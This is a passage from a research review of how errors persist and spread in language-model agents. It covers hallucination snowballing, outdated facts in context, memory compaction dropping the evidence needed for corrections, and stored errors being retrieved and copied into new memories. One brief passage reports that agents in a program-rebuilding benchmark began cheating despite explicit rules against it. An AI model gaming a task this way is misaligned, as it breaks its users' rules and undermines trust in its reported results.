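Chakrabarti (2026) claims in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint, that snowballing gets worse as models improve. The evidence comes from long factual answers in English, such as biographies, written by three families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For most of the analysis, a Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported.

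The table below shows how often unsupported claims followed supported claims and how often they followed other unsupported claims, for four sizes of Qwen3. It includes only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which partly controls for subjects a model has learned almost nothing about.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
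|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

As models get larger, both error rates fall, and from 1.7 billion parameters upwards the difference between them hardly changes. The ratio between them still rises, mainly because errors after a supported claim become rarer. The claim that larger models snowball faster is based on this rise in the ratio.

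The same thing happens over whole answers. On one benchmark, the error rate at the start of an answer was 63 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11 per cent for the largest. By the end, these rates had risen by 14 and 153 per cent of their starting values, which implies final rates of roughly 72 and 28 per cent. Although the largest model's error rate grew more, the model was still more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest was at the start.

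Chakrabarti also tries to separate the chance element in a first error from what persists afterwards. At each point, a larger model serves as a reference. For every possible next token x, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability that the tested model gives the token and p_O is the probability that the reference model gives it. Averaged over the tested model's own probabilities, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

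E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The average disagreement, E[δ], measures the general gap between the models, which Chakrabarti calls bias. The variance measures how much the disagreement differs between candidate tokens. Chakrabarti calls this risk, because when the variance is high, the disagreement depends heavily on which token the random draw picks.

Suppose a model is unsure whether someone was born in 1952 or 1957, and it writes 1957. Another sample might have given 1952. Once the year is written, the next few words are easy to predict, so the model's uncertainty drops, although the year is no better supported than before. In the Qwen3 models, the model's own uncertainty halved within one token of the start of a false claim, while the risk took about three to five tokens to halve. A detector that measures only the model's uncertainty could therefore miss that the model is still building on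 a guess. But a few tokens is less than a sentence, so this doesn't explain why a false note would persist for hundreds of steps.

The table alone doesn't show that one false claim causes the next, because difficult facts may come close together in an answer. Chakrabarti therefore intervened during generation, using the reference model to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent across six models. Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model afterwards and calls the result a ceiling, since the method requires a larger model running alongside.

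A more targeted test applied the adjustment only between a false claim and the next claim, and prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second false claims. This result is weaker than it looks because Chakrabarti had selected comparison answers whose second claim was false, so almost any change to the text could only have helped.

It is unclear whether the finding holds for agents, because the models had reasoning switched off and the study excludes reasoning chains, dialogue and code. The trend also wasn't uniform across model families. On the biographies, the larger of two OLMo models worsened less over the course of an answer than the smaller one, although the estimates were imprecise. The results do support the more modest conclusion that a lower error rate doesn't by itself remove the tendency for errors to follow one another.

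### When the right fact is already in the context

A model's context often contains a true statement alongside an old or false one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outdated statement interferes. For each of 74 questions, a model received four numbered statements and was told that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. In one version, the four statements were the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, an outdated version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement.

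Without the outdated statement, the benchmark scored every answer from both models as correct. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where adding the statement turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated answer, even though the context also contained the current fact and the rule for choosing it.

To use the current fact, the model has to detect that two statements conflict, compare their numbers and apply the rule. The outdated statement already contains an answer in the right form. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiment didn't examine what happened inside the models.

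The test materials may also have exaggerated the effect. The "current" facts were often invented, for example that Germany is in Africa, while the "outdated" ones matched what the models had learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore don't attribute the whole effect to the statements being outdated. But in this test, training alone usually didn't override the current fact. Qwen2.5, for example, answered that Germany was in Africa, and switched to Europe only when the context also included the outdated statement. Something similar may have happened with the Tea, if Gemini's training suggested it and the goals or summaries then repeated it.

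This workshop paper tested only two models from one family, and Qwen3 had its reasoning switched off. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports a similar effect even when the context stated which value was current. It compares contexts that gave only the current value with contexts that said the value "was A; is now B". On 130 questions, the longer wording reduced accuracy from 95.4 to 84.6 per cent and raised the share of outdated answers from 0.8 to 14.6 per cent. In a separate test with 40 synthetic items, however, the model got every item right when it had the current source and a warning, even though the outdated summary was still in the context.

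Similar failures occur with longer memories. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya tested Qwen3-32B on questions about past conversations. The model sometimes made up an answer even though the correct one was already in its context.

Laban and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's own earlier answers can make its later ones worse. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces of an instruction in one message. It scored 76.6 when the user revealed the pieces one at a time and then repeated them all at the end. The last message contained the same information in both cases, but in the second it followed a conversation that included the model's premature attempts.

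### Whether reasoning models check themselves

Many of these results come from models that did not reason at length before answering. Current models usually do, and there is good evidence that this helps. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5 per cent of the time with reasoning switched off and 89.4 per cent of the time with it on. Qwen3's reasoning versions also avoided self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment.

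The benefit isn't universal. In Tsui's data, one small model trained on reasoning examples still had a blind spot of 49 per cent on the easiest questions. In Laban and colleagues' study, the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others when instructions arrived in pieces. Their replies were on average a third longer, which gave them more room for assumptions. A model's early guess there may have fitted everything it had read so far, so rereading its answer for mistakes wouldn't have revealed the error.

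Newer evidence from mathematics suggests that reasoning models also get stuck on their own mistakes. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to redirect four reasoning models after they had gone wrong. Inserting an instruction into a model's reasoning did not reliably change its course, but putting the same instruction in a new user message did. This partly conflicts with Tsui's success with "Wait", perhaps because Tsui used planted errors and models that did not normally reason at length. But it fits Tsui's broader finding that models treat text differently depending on whose turn it appears in.

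A model may also fail to fix an error it knows about. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, the four models mostly failed to notice their own errors. Even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems. These were older, fairly small models without extended reasoning, so the figure is weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would do.

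The larger gap in the evidence is that most tests of self-correction use mathematics or logic problems, which contain everything needed to find the mistake. An agent's notes often concern things outside the context. If an agent has noted that a customer approved a design on Tuesday, a reasoning model can't find out whether that is true by thinking longer. It would have to open the customer's email, which it can do only if it still has access and can tell which email to open.

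## Why a correction fails once the evidence has been dropped

If an agent doesn't check its own notes, a user may still notice a mistake in them and tell the agent that something is wrong, and perhaps where. But this may not help if the note contains only a conclusion and the agent no longer has the evidence for it.

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, argues that a correction acts on the computation behind an answer, not on the answer itself. If a memory keeps the answer but drops the inputs, the model cannot redo the computation. The preprint has one author, an independent researcher, and most of its tests use small arithmetic problems.

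### Seven notebooks and nine pens

In one of Kwon's problems, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The notebooks cost $28 and the pens cost $18, so the total is $46. But the conversation includes a false claim that the pens come to $27, and the model uses that figure and gives a total of $55. A new session then starts with only a short memory of the old one. The user says the pen subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total.

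If the memory contains only the total of $55, a model told that this is wrong can't work out the right total. If the memory also contains the $27 recorded for the pens, the model can subtract it to find that the notebooks cost $28, but it still can't work out the correct cost of the pens. If the memory contains the quantities and prices, the model can multiply 9 pens by $2, add $28 for the notebooks and get $46.

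A more capable model would be equally stuck with the first memory. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the general problem in one line, where C is compaction and H₁ and H₂ are two histories:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), H₁ ≠ H₂

For example, if the shopper had bought 10 pens instead of 9, the same false claim would still have put "$55" in memory, but the right total would have been $48. The model would get the same text in both cases, so it could give the right total in both only by luck.

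Kwon calls a memory a *re-derivation basis* if it meets two conditions:

1. The correct answer is a deterministic function of the memory, and the reader can carry out that function.
2. The memory is closed under correction: applying the corrected operation to it gives the corrected answer.

The list of quantities and prices meets both conditions, and "$55" meets neither. Whether a memory is sufficient also depends on the correction. If the user had said that the pens cost $18, a memory containing $27 and $55 would have been enough, because 55 − 27 + 18 = 46. The inputs to a calculation are often records themselves and can be wrong. If the shop had really charged $3 per pen, even the full list would have given the wrong total, and the model would have needed the receipt.

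### The experiment

Kwon measures how often a correction works with the Reclaim Rate:

RR(π, g) = Pr[M(m, δ) = y* | drift]

Here M is the model, y* is the correct answer and δ is a correction that names the error without giving the answer. Compression policy π produces the memory m at integrity g, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the source is kept. "Drift" means the model has already committed to a wrong answer.

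The experiment used 32 arithmetic problems and 32 logic puzzles on topics such as seating and ordering. Each conversation began with the problem and a planted error, and up to eight more turns reused the wrong figure. Kwon then filled in a template to make a memory of limited length. The "lossy" version kept the conclusion and dropped the inputs as integrity fell, while the "source-first" version kept the inputs and dropped the conclusion. To test whether a longer memory would help regardless of its content, a third, control version added neutral filler to the lossy memory until it was at least as long as the source-first one.

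At the two lowest integrity levels, where the lossy memory no longer contained the prices and quantities, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model recovered the right total at most 1 per cent of the time. xAI's Grok 4.3, tested on eight of the problems, never did. The filler made no difference. With source-first memories, Llama recovered the total 99 per cent of the time and Grok always did.

When the whole conversation stayed in the context, the same kind of correction worked on Llama 79 per cent of the time after one turn and 50 per cent after eight. Llama often kept its earlier answer, but the numbers it needed to correct that answer were still in the context.

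Kwon acknowledges that the near-zero recovery on arithmetic follows from the definitions, since no model can multiply numbers it doesn't have. The logic puzzles are more informative because their lossy memories kept a garbled clue. Grok solved 42 to 50 per cent of the puzzles from this clue, compared with 12 per cent when the memory listed only the possible answers. Llama did no better with the clue than without it. So a capable model can sometimes reconstruct an answer from partial evidence.

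The definitions don't settle what a model does when it can't recompute an answer, or how often real summaries leave it in that position.

### When an empty memory is better

Kwon compared a memory that contained only the old wrong total with an empty one. The model can't work out the right total from either, so the test shows whether it declines to answer or gives a wrong number. The table gives the results for eight models. The last column comes from a separate test with the old total in memory, in which the model had to return a number.

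| Model | Wrong answer with old total in memory | Wrong answer with empty memory | Repeated old total when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% | not tested |
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

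When the models were free to decline, four of the eight did worse with a lossy memory than with an empty one, which is the result in the paper's subtitle. The other four always declined. The split doesn't follow model size, since GPT-4o mini declined as reliably as the larger models. Whenever Grok answered, it repeated the old total, but more than half of DeepSeek's and Qwen's wrong answers were new numbers.

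Tests with planted errors may exaggerate the danger. When Llama made its own arithmetic mistakes and then lost the inputs, it declined to answer in all ten cases. But a model may not decline on every task. In a test based on dialogues about restaurants, trains and taxis, Opus gave a wrong time in 49 per cent of cases when its memory contained one, and never when the memory was empty. It always added that the time was unverified, but a program that extracted only the time would have dropped that warning.

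The forced answers matter for agents because many tools require a value in every field. With an empty memory, the forced answers were also wrong, but they never matched the old total, because a guess is unlikely to hit any particular number. The old total may be a better rough estimate than a guess, since $55 isn't far from $46. But it looks consistent with everything else the agent derived from it, so comparing records may not reveal the error.

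Kwon also tried a benchmark in which a customer-service agent exchanges items in an order. The agent had to act on a lossy memory in 12 cases. GPT-5.4 and Opus always passed the customer to a human when they had that option. Without it, GPT-5.4 made a wrong exchange 79 per cent of the time. Opus did so 4 per cent of the time, mostly because it refused to act. The test was small, but it suggests that tools should give an agent a way to report that it lacks the necessary information.

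*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) seems to find the opposite of Kwon's result. Liu and Zhao gave three models questions that depended on a stored fact. Compared with a correct memory, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. However, Liu and Zhao presumably count declining to answer as a failure, while Kwon treats it as the safer outcome. The better measure depends on the application. Declining does little harm if the agent can ask the user, but may do a lot if the agent is working alone overnight.

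Some evidence also suggests that a memory can do harm even when the experience behind it was sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 used lessons distilled from correct solutions to ARC-AGI problems, which are visual pattern puzzles, and then failed 54 per cent of a set of problems it had previously solved without memory. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the set contained only earlier successes and the score could not improve on a second attempt. Still, keeping the original episodes worked about as well as the rewriting methods in the study, so rewriting brought no clear benefit.

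### A running total over eight steps

Agents often write new notes from old ones, so Kwon tested a chain of steps in which each step revealed one purchase and asked for the total so far. The first subtotal included a planted error of $7. Only a memory of at most 200 characters passed from each step to the next.

With lossy memories, Llama averaged 0.7 wrong answers in one-step chains and 7.3 in eight-step chains, while Sonnet's average rose from 0.8 to 7.0. A correction at the end of the eight-step chains never recovered the right total. Chains without the planted error had no wrong answers at any length.

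Kwon calls this a cascade, but the error may not have grown. Similarly, in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, one wrong total makes all later totals wrong even if every later addition is correct. A repair rate close to zero would be enough to produce these results, even without new mistakes.

The error-free chains also show why lossy memories can look adequate. As long as the total was right, the model needed nothing else to continue. A developer who tested only such runs would have seen no errors and would not have discovered the missing inputs until a total needed correcting.

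### Keeping the inputs instead

Kwon's remedy is a source-first note, which keeps the facts needed to recompute an answer and leaves out the answer if space is short. A short prompt can tell the model to write notes this way. If there is room, the note can also include the answer, but this is slightly risky with weak models. Llama recovered the right total 95 per cent of the time from notes with both the facts and the answer, and 100 per cent of the time from notes with only the facts.

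Kwon built these notes by hand, knowing which facts mattered. An agent has to guess which facts will matter before anyone has found the error. When Llama wrote the notes from the prompt, corrections succeeded 49 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the task and on which model read the notes. When Sonnet both wrote and read them, corrections always succeeded on the arithmetic problems.

An ordinary summary written by Sonnet did nearly as well, at 91 per cent. Capable models apparently tend to keep the prices and quantities even without special instructions, so Llama's ordinary summaries did poorly largely because Llama is a weak writer. But corrections based on memories from mem0, a tool that extracts separate facts from a conversation, rarely worked with either model. When Llama wrote the memories, each contained an average of 38 numbers that hadn't appeared in the conversation, some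 validly calculated and others invented.

Source-first notes also need enough space for the whole list of purchases. A 300-character note could hold about 5 purchases, and a 600-character note about 14. Corrections worked 88 per cent of the time when the whole list fit, and never when even one item was missing. In four-step chains, source-first notes allowed 75 per cent of corrections to succeed on Llama and 69 per cent on Sonnet. In eight-step chains, the list exceeded the 200-character limit, so source-first notes did no better than lossy ones.

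Irrelevant material can also use up the space. Kwon mixed four purchases with items that the shopper had considered but not bought. A note that listed everything in order until it was full became useless once there were eight unbought items, but a note with only the four purchases kept working. In a small test where a model had to pick out the purchases itself, 62 to 88 per cent of corrections succeeded.

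In a more realistic test, a rule such as an exemption or a rate determined an amount of money but appeared only briefly in a session of about 25 turns. Llama wrote the summary and GPT-4o mini answered from it. As the space for the summary shrank, the success rate of corrections fell from 46 per cent to zero with ordinary summaries, but stayed between 56 and 82 per cent with source-first ones. So the source-first prompt can help even when nobody tells the summarising model which fact matters.

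When a source-first note was missing part of the list, Opus added up the remaining items and presented the result as the total in all 96 trials. After a short label was added showing how many of the original items the note contained, Opus flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only 6.

A more dependable check is to compute the answer from both the note and the full source before the agent discards the source. If the answers differ, the note has lost something important. This check caught all 456 incomplete notes in Kwon's data and didn't rely on the reader. It works only when a program can calculate the answer, and it can't detect errors in the full source.

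It is unclear how much of an agent's work resembles these problems. Kwon had two models label 100 agent task records by whether they contained a compact, checkable source. One model found such a source in 61 records and the other in 99. Many decisions rest on judgement about scattered evidence, such as whether a customer is likely to accept a delay, and an agent could not recompute those exactly from a short list of inputs.

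### What ordinary summaries lose

Developers usually ask for summaries that contain more than conclusions. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt from OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. The prompt contains instructions to include key decisions, constraints and next steps, as well as "critical data, examples, or references needed to continue". But in the running-total test, the agent needed only the total to continue, and needed the purchases only to correct it. The next model also receives the summary with an instruction to avoid duplicating work, which may make it less likely to recompute anything.

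Several studies have measured how much information compaction loses. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compaction lost 60 per cent of facts and 54 per cent of project constraints. The model then used reasonable defaults without producing an error. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) put conversations through three rounds of compaction, each of which shortened the text to about a sixth of its length. Afterwards, 62 per cent of general knowledge survived, but only 31.5 per cent of facts about particular events. Both studies propose alternatives to compaction. The losses also depend heavily on how much the summary has to leave out.

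The effect on later work is also substantial in some tests. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) had models compact their context to 10 per cent of its length in search, coding and workspace tasks. The models' success rates afterwards ranged from 46.0 to 68.5 per cent. These rates reflect every kind of summary error, so they don't show how many failures came from missing evidence.

Liu and Zhao audited 400 memories that models had written from long conversations, each with citations to passages in the conversation. The cited passages were not enough to support 42.5 per cent of the memories in one set of conversations and 51 per cent in the other. When the researchers searched the rest of the earlier conversation, they found support for about 60 per cent of these. Most of the weakly cited memories were therefore valid, but an agent that checked only the citations might have thrown them out.

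Between 17 and 21 per cent of all memories still lacked support after the search. In one example, the original sentence was about a woman who hoped to set up a sports academy, but the stored memory was that she was already building it. An agent could easily correct this from the original sentence, but it couldn't tell from the memory alone that the academy was only a plan. The search covered at most 12 extra passages per memory, so it may have missed some support. Models also assigned most of the labels, although human reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of a sample.

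### Agents that can reopen the source

The agent can redo the work if the original conversation or file still exists and it can find the relevant part. Kwon accepts this exception, which applies to many programming agents because they keep their code and results on disk.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in this position on tasks that included reproducing machine-learning papers and rebuilding command-line programs. They set the context size that triggered compaction at values from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. Yet the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on the setting. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could recover most of what the summaries had dropped because the goal stayed fixed and they could reread their own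 files.

The older GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust. On the paper-reproduction task, its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction happened earliest. Saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it didn't improve the results for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on that task fell to about 0.24. The study covered only a few tasks, with two runs of each per setting, but it suggests that access to the evidence isn't always enough. The agent also has to realise that it needs the file and find the right passage.

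Search can fail for a similar reason. When Kwon's system searched the old conversation for prices and quantities, only 9 per cent of corrections succeeded, about the same as when it searched for the text of the correction. The conversation had given the prices and quantities once and then repeated the wrong total many times, so the search mostly returned the wrong total.

Other studies give more support for keeping the original text. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) reports that storing short verbatim excerpts from a long conversation works better than storing facts a model extracted from it. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) linked summaries to an unaltered log, which their system consulted only when a summary seemed insufficient. The system answered 85.1 per cent of questions about long conversations correctly, compared with 87.3 per cent when it always used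 the log, and needed less than half as much input text. These tests didn't involve a wrong answer repeated over many turns, which may be why retrieval worked better than in Kwon's tests. However, the survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) reports that developers seldom design agent memories to link to their sources.

Some evidence exists only in the conversation. In the program-rebuilding task, the instructions included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the compaction prompt included a request for constraints. Each later summary drew on the previous one, so the agent couldn't recover a rule once a summary had omitted it. The omissions don't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

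Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real programming sessions. The next summary after a compaction dropped 6 per cent of users' requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a missing feature requirement from the code it has already written. But if the summary omits a user's instruction not to touch the payment system, the agent can't learn from rereading the code that its plan to rewrite that system is wrong.

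## How a stored error is retrieved, cited and copied into new memories

Unlike a compaction summary, which serves one job, a long-term memory store carries records into later sessions, where the user may not know they exist. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that saved a photo of a wallflower under the label "frangipani". When the user later asked which photos showed frangipani, the assistant found the record, cited it and returned the wallflower, which was the right answer given what was in its memory.

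Jiang and colleagues follow records through four stages. At the writing stage, the model turns a piece of conversation into a record. At the updating stage, it adds the record to the store or merges it with an older one on the same subject. At the retrieval stage, the system selects the few records most similar to the question, whether or not they are true. The model then answers from those records. The false label probably made the wallflower record easier to find, because the label matched a word in the question.

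The researchers tested a model with 4 billion parameters on Mem-Gallery, a benchmark of conversations with text and images spread over several sessions. The model answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly. The researchers replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct one and checked whether this fixed the answer. They traced 394 of the failures to a stage in this way. Retrieval accounted for 34 per cent of the traced failures, writing for 18 per cent, updating for 10 per cent and answering for 38 per cent. Writing and updating errors include lost facts as well as false ones, so wrong records caused at most 28 per cent of the traced failures.

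### Writing and updating

An agent can write a wrong record by getting the status of a statement wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the memory stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that nobody had acknowledged, the agents recorded 86 to 100 per cent as confirmed information or as facts about the user. This makes the record of a decision that Philip Ward never made seem less unusual, although the figure doesn't show how often agents store such proposals. OpenJarvis also kept the restrictions on a stored proposal in only 4 to 11 per cent of cases, so "aisle seats for this trip" could easily become "aisle seats".

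Later updates could correct such a record, but they can also make it worse. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and found that the memories became substantially more likely to have the wrong time for an event, or to describe something planned or uncertain as if it had happened.

An update may also miss the record it should replace. Many systems look for the old record by similarity, so they can edit only what the search finds. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system in which the model GLM-4.6 decided what to rewrite or delete. In the easier version of the test, a search ranked the current version of a fact first 95 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when new statements used a short form of a name, because the system's search for records to update often missed the older record with the full name, which then stayed in the store beside the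 new one. In the audit of personal agents, Hermes also kept outdated values after a revision in 27 to 47 per cent of cases.

*MoM* (2026) points out that if an agent overwrites a correct value with a wrong one, it can't recover the correct one from memory. Ordinary databases solve this by keeping the old version and marking it as superseded. That works less well for an agent, because a language model has to work out which records concern the same thing and may mark the wrong one. The model that reads the store also has room for only a few records at a time.

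### What a planted error does

To measure the effect of a single error, Jiang and colleagues chose questions that their system answered correctly and then edited the records behind the answers. In one type of edit, called distortion, they replaced the right value with a plausible wrong one. In another, they removed the fact. The conversation then continued to its end, with the usual merges, and the system answered the question again.

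Any change to a memory can alter a model's later output, even if no fact changes. The researchers therefore ran each test a second time with a harmless edit, usually reordering the sentences in the same records. They counted only the difference between the two runs as the effect of the error.

After a distortion, the system gave a wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent after a harmless edit. The false value was still in memory at the end of the conversation in 80 per cent of cases. The system retrieved an affected record every time, and it quoted one as evidence in 97 per cent of its wrong answers.

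The harm depended mostly on whether the store held other evidence for the right answer, such as a second record or the original photo:

| Planted error | Other evidence | Cases | Wrong answers after the error | Wrong answers after the harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False value | no | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| False value | yes | 58 | 12% | 2% |
| Missing fact | no | 49 | 61% | 2% |
| Missing fact | yes | 81 | 9% | 4% |

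A false value raised the failure rate by 68 points when it was the only evidence, and by 10 points when there was other evidence. A missing fact did nearly as much damage, but it is easier to notice. In one case, a record said that warehouses near airports can cut delivery lead times by 20 to 40 per cent, and the researchers replaced the figure with "a significant amount". The resulting answer was obviously vague, and a check found that no record gave the size of the reduction. A record with a false percentage would have passed that check. When the model looked for faults without being told that its answer was wrong, it missed two thirds of the distortions.

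These results come from one benchmark, and the same 30-billion-parameter model ran the memory, made the edits and judged the answers. The researchers kept a distortion only if the model gave the false value when it read only the edited records. The 43 points therefore apply to errors that could already mislead the model, and an average error in a real memory store may do less harm.

MemDoctor is a repair method in which the model works backwards from its answer through the four stages. The system accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory. With the 4-billion-parameter model, MemDoctor raised accuracy on Mem-Gallery from 72.7 to 75.6 per cent, fixing 94 of the 467 wrong answers and breaking 44 of the 1,244 right ones. The researchers discarded each repair before the next question, so they didn't test whether a repaired store stays in better condition.

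### Agents that copy their earlier work

Some agents also store whole tasks, with the steps they took, and retrieve similar ones as worked examples for new tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car and one identified types of network attack. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which is useful if the stored output was right.

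The researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 examples and varied which finished tasks it added. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed successfully.

| Finished tasks added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that were close enough to the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

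Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. On the driving task, the researchers also ran versions that retrieved the same examples with the agent's path replaced by the correct one. When the agent stored everything, it fell further behind the corrected version as the run went on, as one would expect if it was copying errors and storing the copies. With the strict filter, it gradually caught up with the corrected version.

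Xiong and colleagues call the strict filter human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing outputs with the answer key, which an agent at work rarely has. Using a language model as the filter is more realistic. This nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but the driving agent performed worse than it had with its starting memory. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old and weak model.

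Judging records by their results had the same weakness. When the agent deleted examples that had repeatedly led to poor outputs, its accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent if the outputs were graded against the answer key, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent if the language model graded them. Grading mistakes can lead the agent to delete good examples and keep bad ones.

### Propagation and reproduction

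A wrong record in an agent's memory can affect many later answers or actions without changing the memory store. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *propagation* and distinguishes it from *reproduction*, in which a wrong record leads the agent to write new wrong records.

Suppose a household robot's memory contains the false rule "Look for the microwave in the cabinets." The error propagates when the robot follows the rule on several tasks, wasting time in the cabinets before it finds the microwave on the counter. Later, the robot reads the logs of those tasks to extract lessons. Because its successful runs began with a search of the cabinets, it writes a new rule, "Start with the cabinets." This can happen even if the old rule isn't in the context, because the logs contain the actions it caused. Deleting the old rule afterwards would leave the logs and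 the new rule in place.

Wang and colleagues use "reproduction" only for newly written rules, summaries and skills, which they call abstractions. Here the word also covers cases where one flawed run in the store leads to another, as probably happened in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, because the effect is much the same.

The distinction matters because reproduction can change the arithmetic of a reused error. Suppose the agent uses a wrong record in k later tasks, and each use has a probability p of producing another wrong record. Each wrong record then has b = kp direct copies on average. Counting copies of copies, the expected number of wrong records that come from one original, including the original, is

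1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b), if b is less than 1

Suppose, for illustration, that an error has a 5 per cent chance of being copied each time its record is used. With 10 uses, b, the average number of new copies made directly from each error, is 0.5, and one error becomes two on average. With 18 uses, b is 0.9 and one error becomes ten on average. If b is above 1, the number of errors grows until something stops it, such as a limit on the size of the store. Errors are therefore more dangerous in records that are used often, and finding an error early reduces b as well as the direct harm. Wang and colleagues define a related quantity for a single round of writing, but they stress that it isn't a count of offspring.

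The researchers' direct evidence for reproduction is weak. They flagged a stored abstraction as harmful if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of the six settings, abstractions written from runs that had used a flagged one were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. However, both generations may have been retrieved for the same difficult tasks. The group sizes are missing, and the researchers have not checked the totals against the original logs. They describe the result as an association consistent with reproduction.

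### Writing lessons and throwing them away

The main experiment in *More Memory, Worse Agents* tested whether agents should keep abstractions at all. It used three open models on household tasks in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and elementary science in ScienceWorld. Each agent worked through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and could update its memory as it went. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks.

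Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that kept only logs of their runs succeeded on an average of 53.5 per cent of the new tasks. Agents that kept only abstractions averaged 49.0 per cent, and agents that kept both averaged 49.3 per cent. Adding abstractions to the logs therefore lowered the average success rate by 4.2 percentage points.

The remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the logs of past tasks and draws general advice from them only when a new task calls for it. For each task, a selector looks at how similar tasks went and chooses whether to show the agent the old logs or have a model draw advice from them. The advice may cover actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. After the task, the agent keeps the log and discards the advice. This method succeeded on 59.9 per cent of the new tasks. The paper also reports that it needed the fewest model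 calls, but the difference from log-only memory was small, at about 9.3 calls per task compared with 9.5.

A closer comparison used the same kind of advice and varied only whether the agent kept it afterwards. On ALFWorld, discarding the advice raised the success rate from 26.7 to 54.7 per cent for Llama-4-Scout and from 92.7 to 96.0 per cent for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. On WebShop, the gains were 12.3 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively. This is good evidence for discarding advice in these settings, but it doesn't show that copying caused the harm, because stored advice could also have misled the agent directly or taken up space in its context.

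The advice was not necessarily false either, because a lesson that was right for one purchase may be wrong for the next. In a separate test on WebShop, GPT-5.5 checked each new skill before the agent could store it, which raised the success rate of abstraction memory from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when the researchers added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty* also attributes the problem to rewriting, because the same experience produced different memories depending on when the agent rewrote it.

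Anti-Persistence doesn't remove the loop entirely. If temporary advice leads to a bad action, the action stays in the log and may influence the next piece of advice. The method also prevents the agent from reusing reliable lessons.

### Three records, or one record three times

Copying an error into new memories may also make it look better supported. Three records of the same claim give an agent more reason to be confident than one record does, but only if they are at least partly independent.

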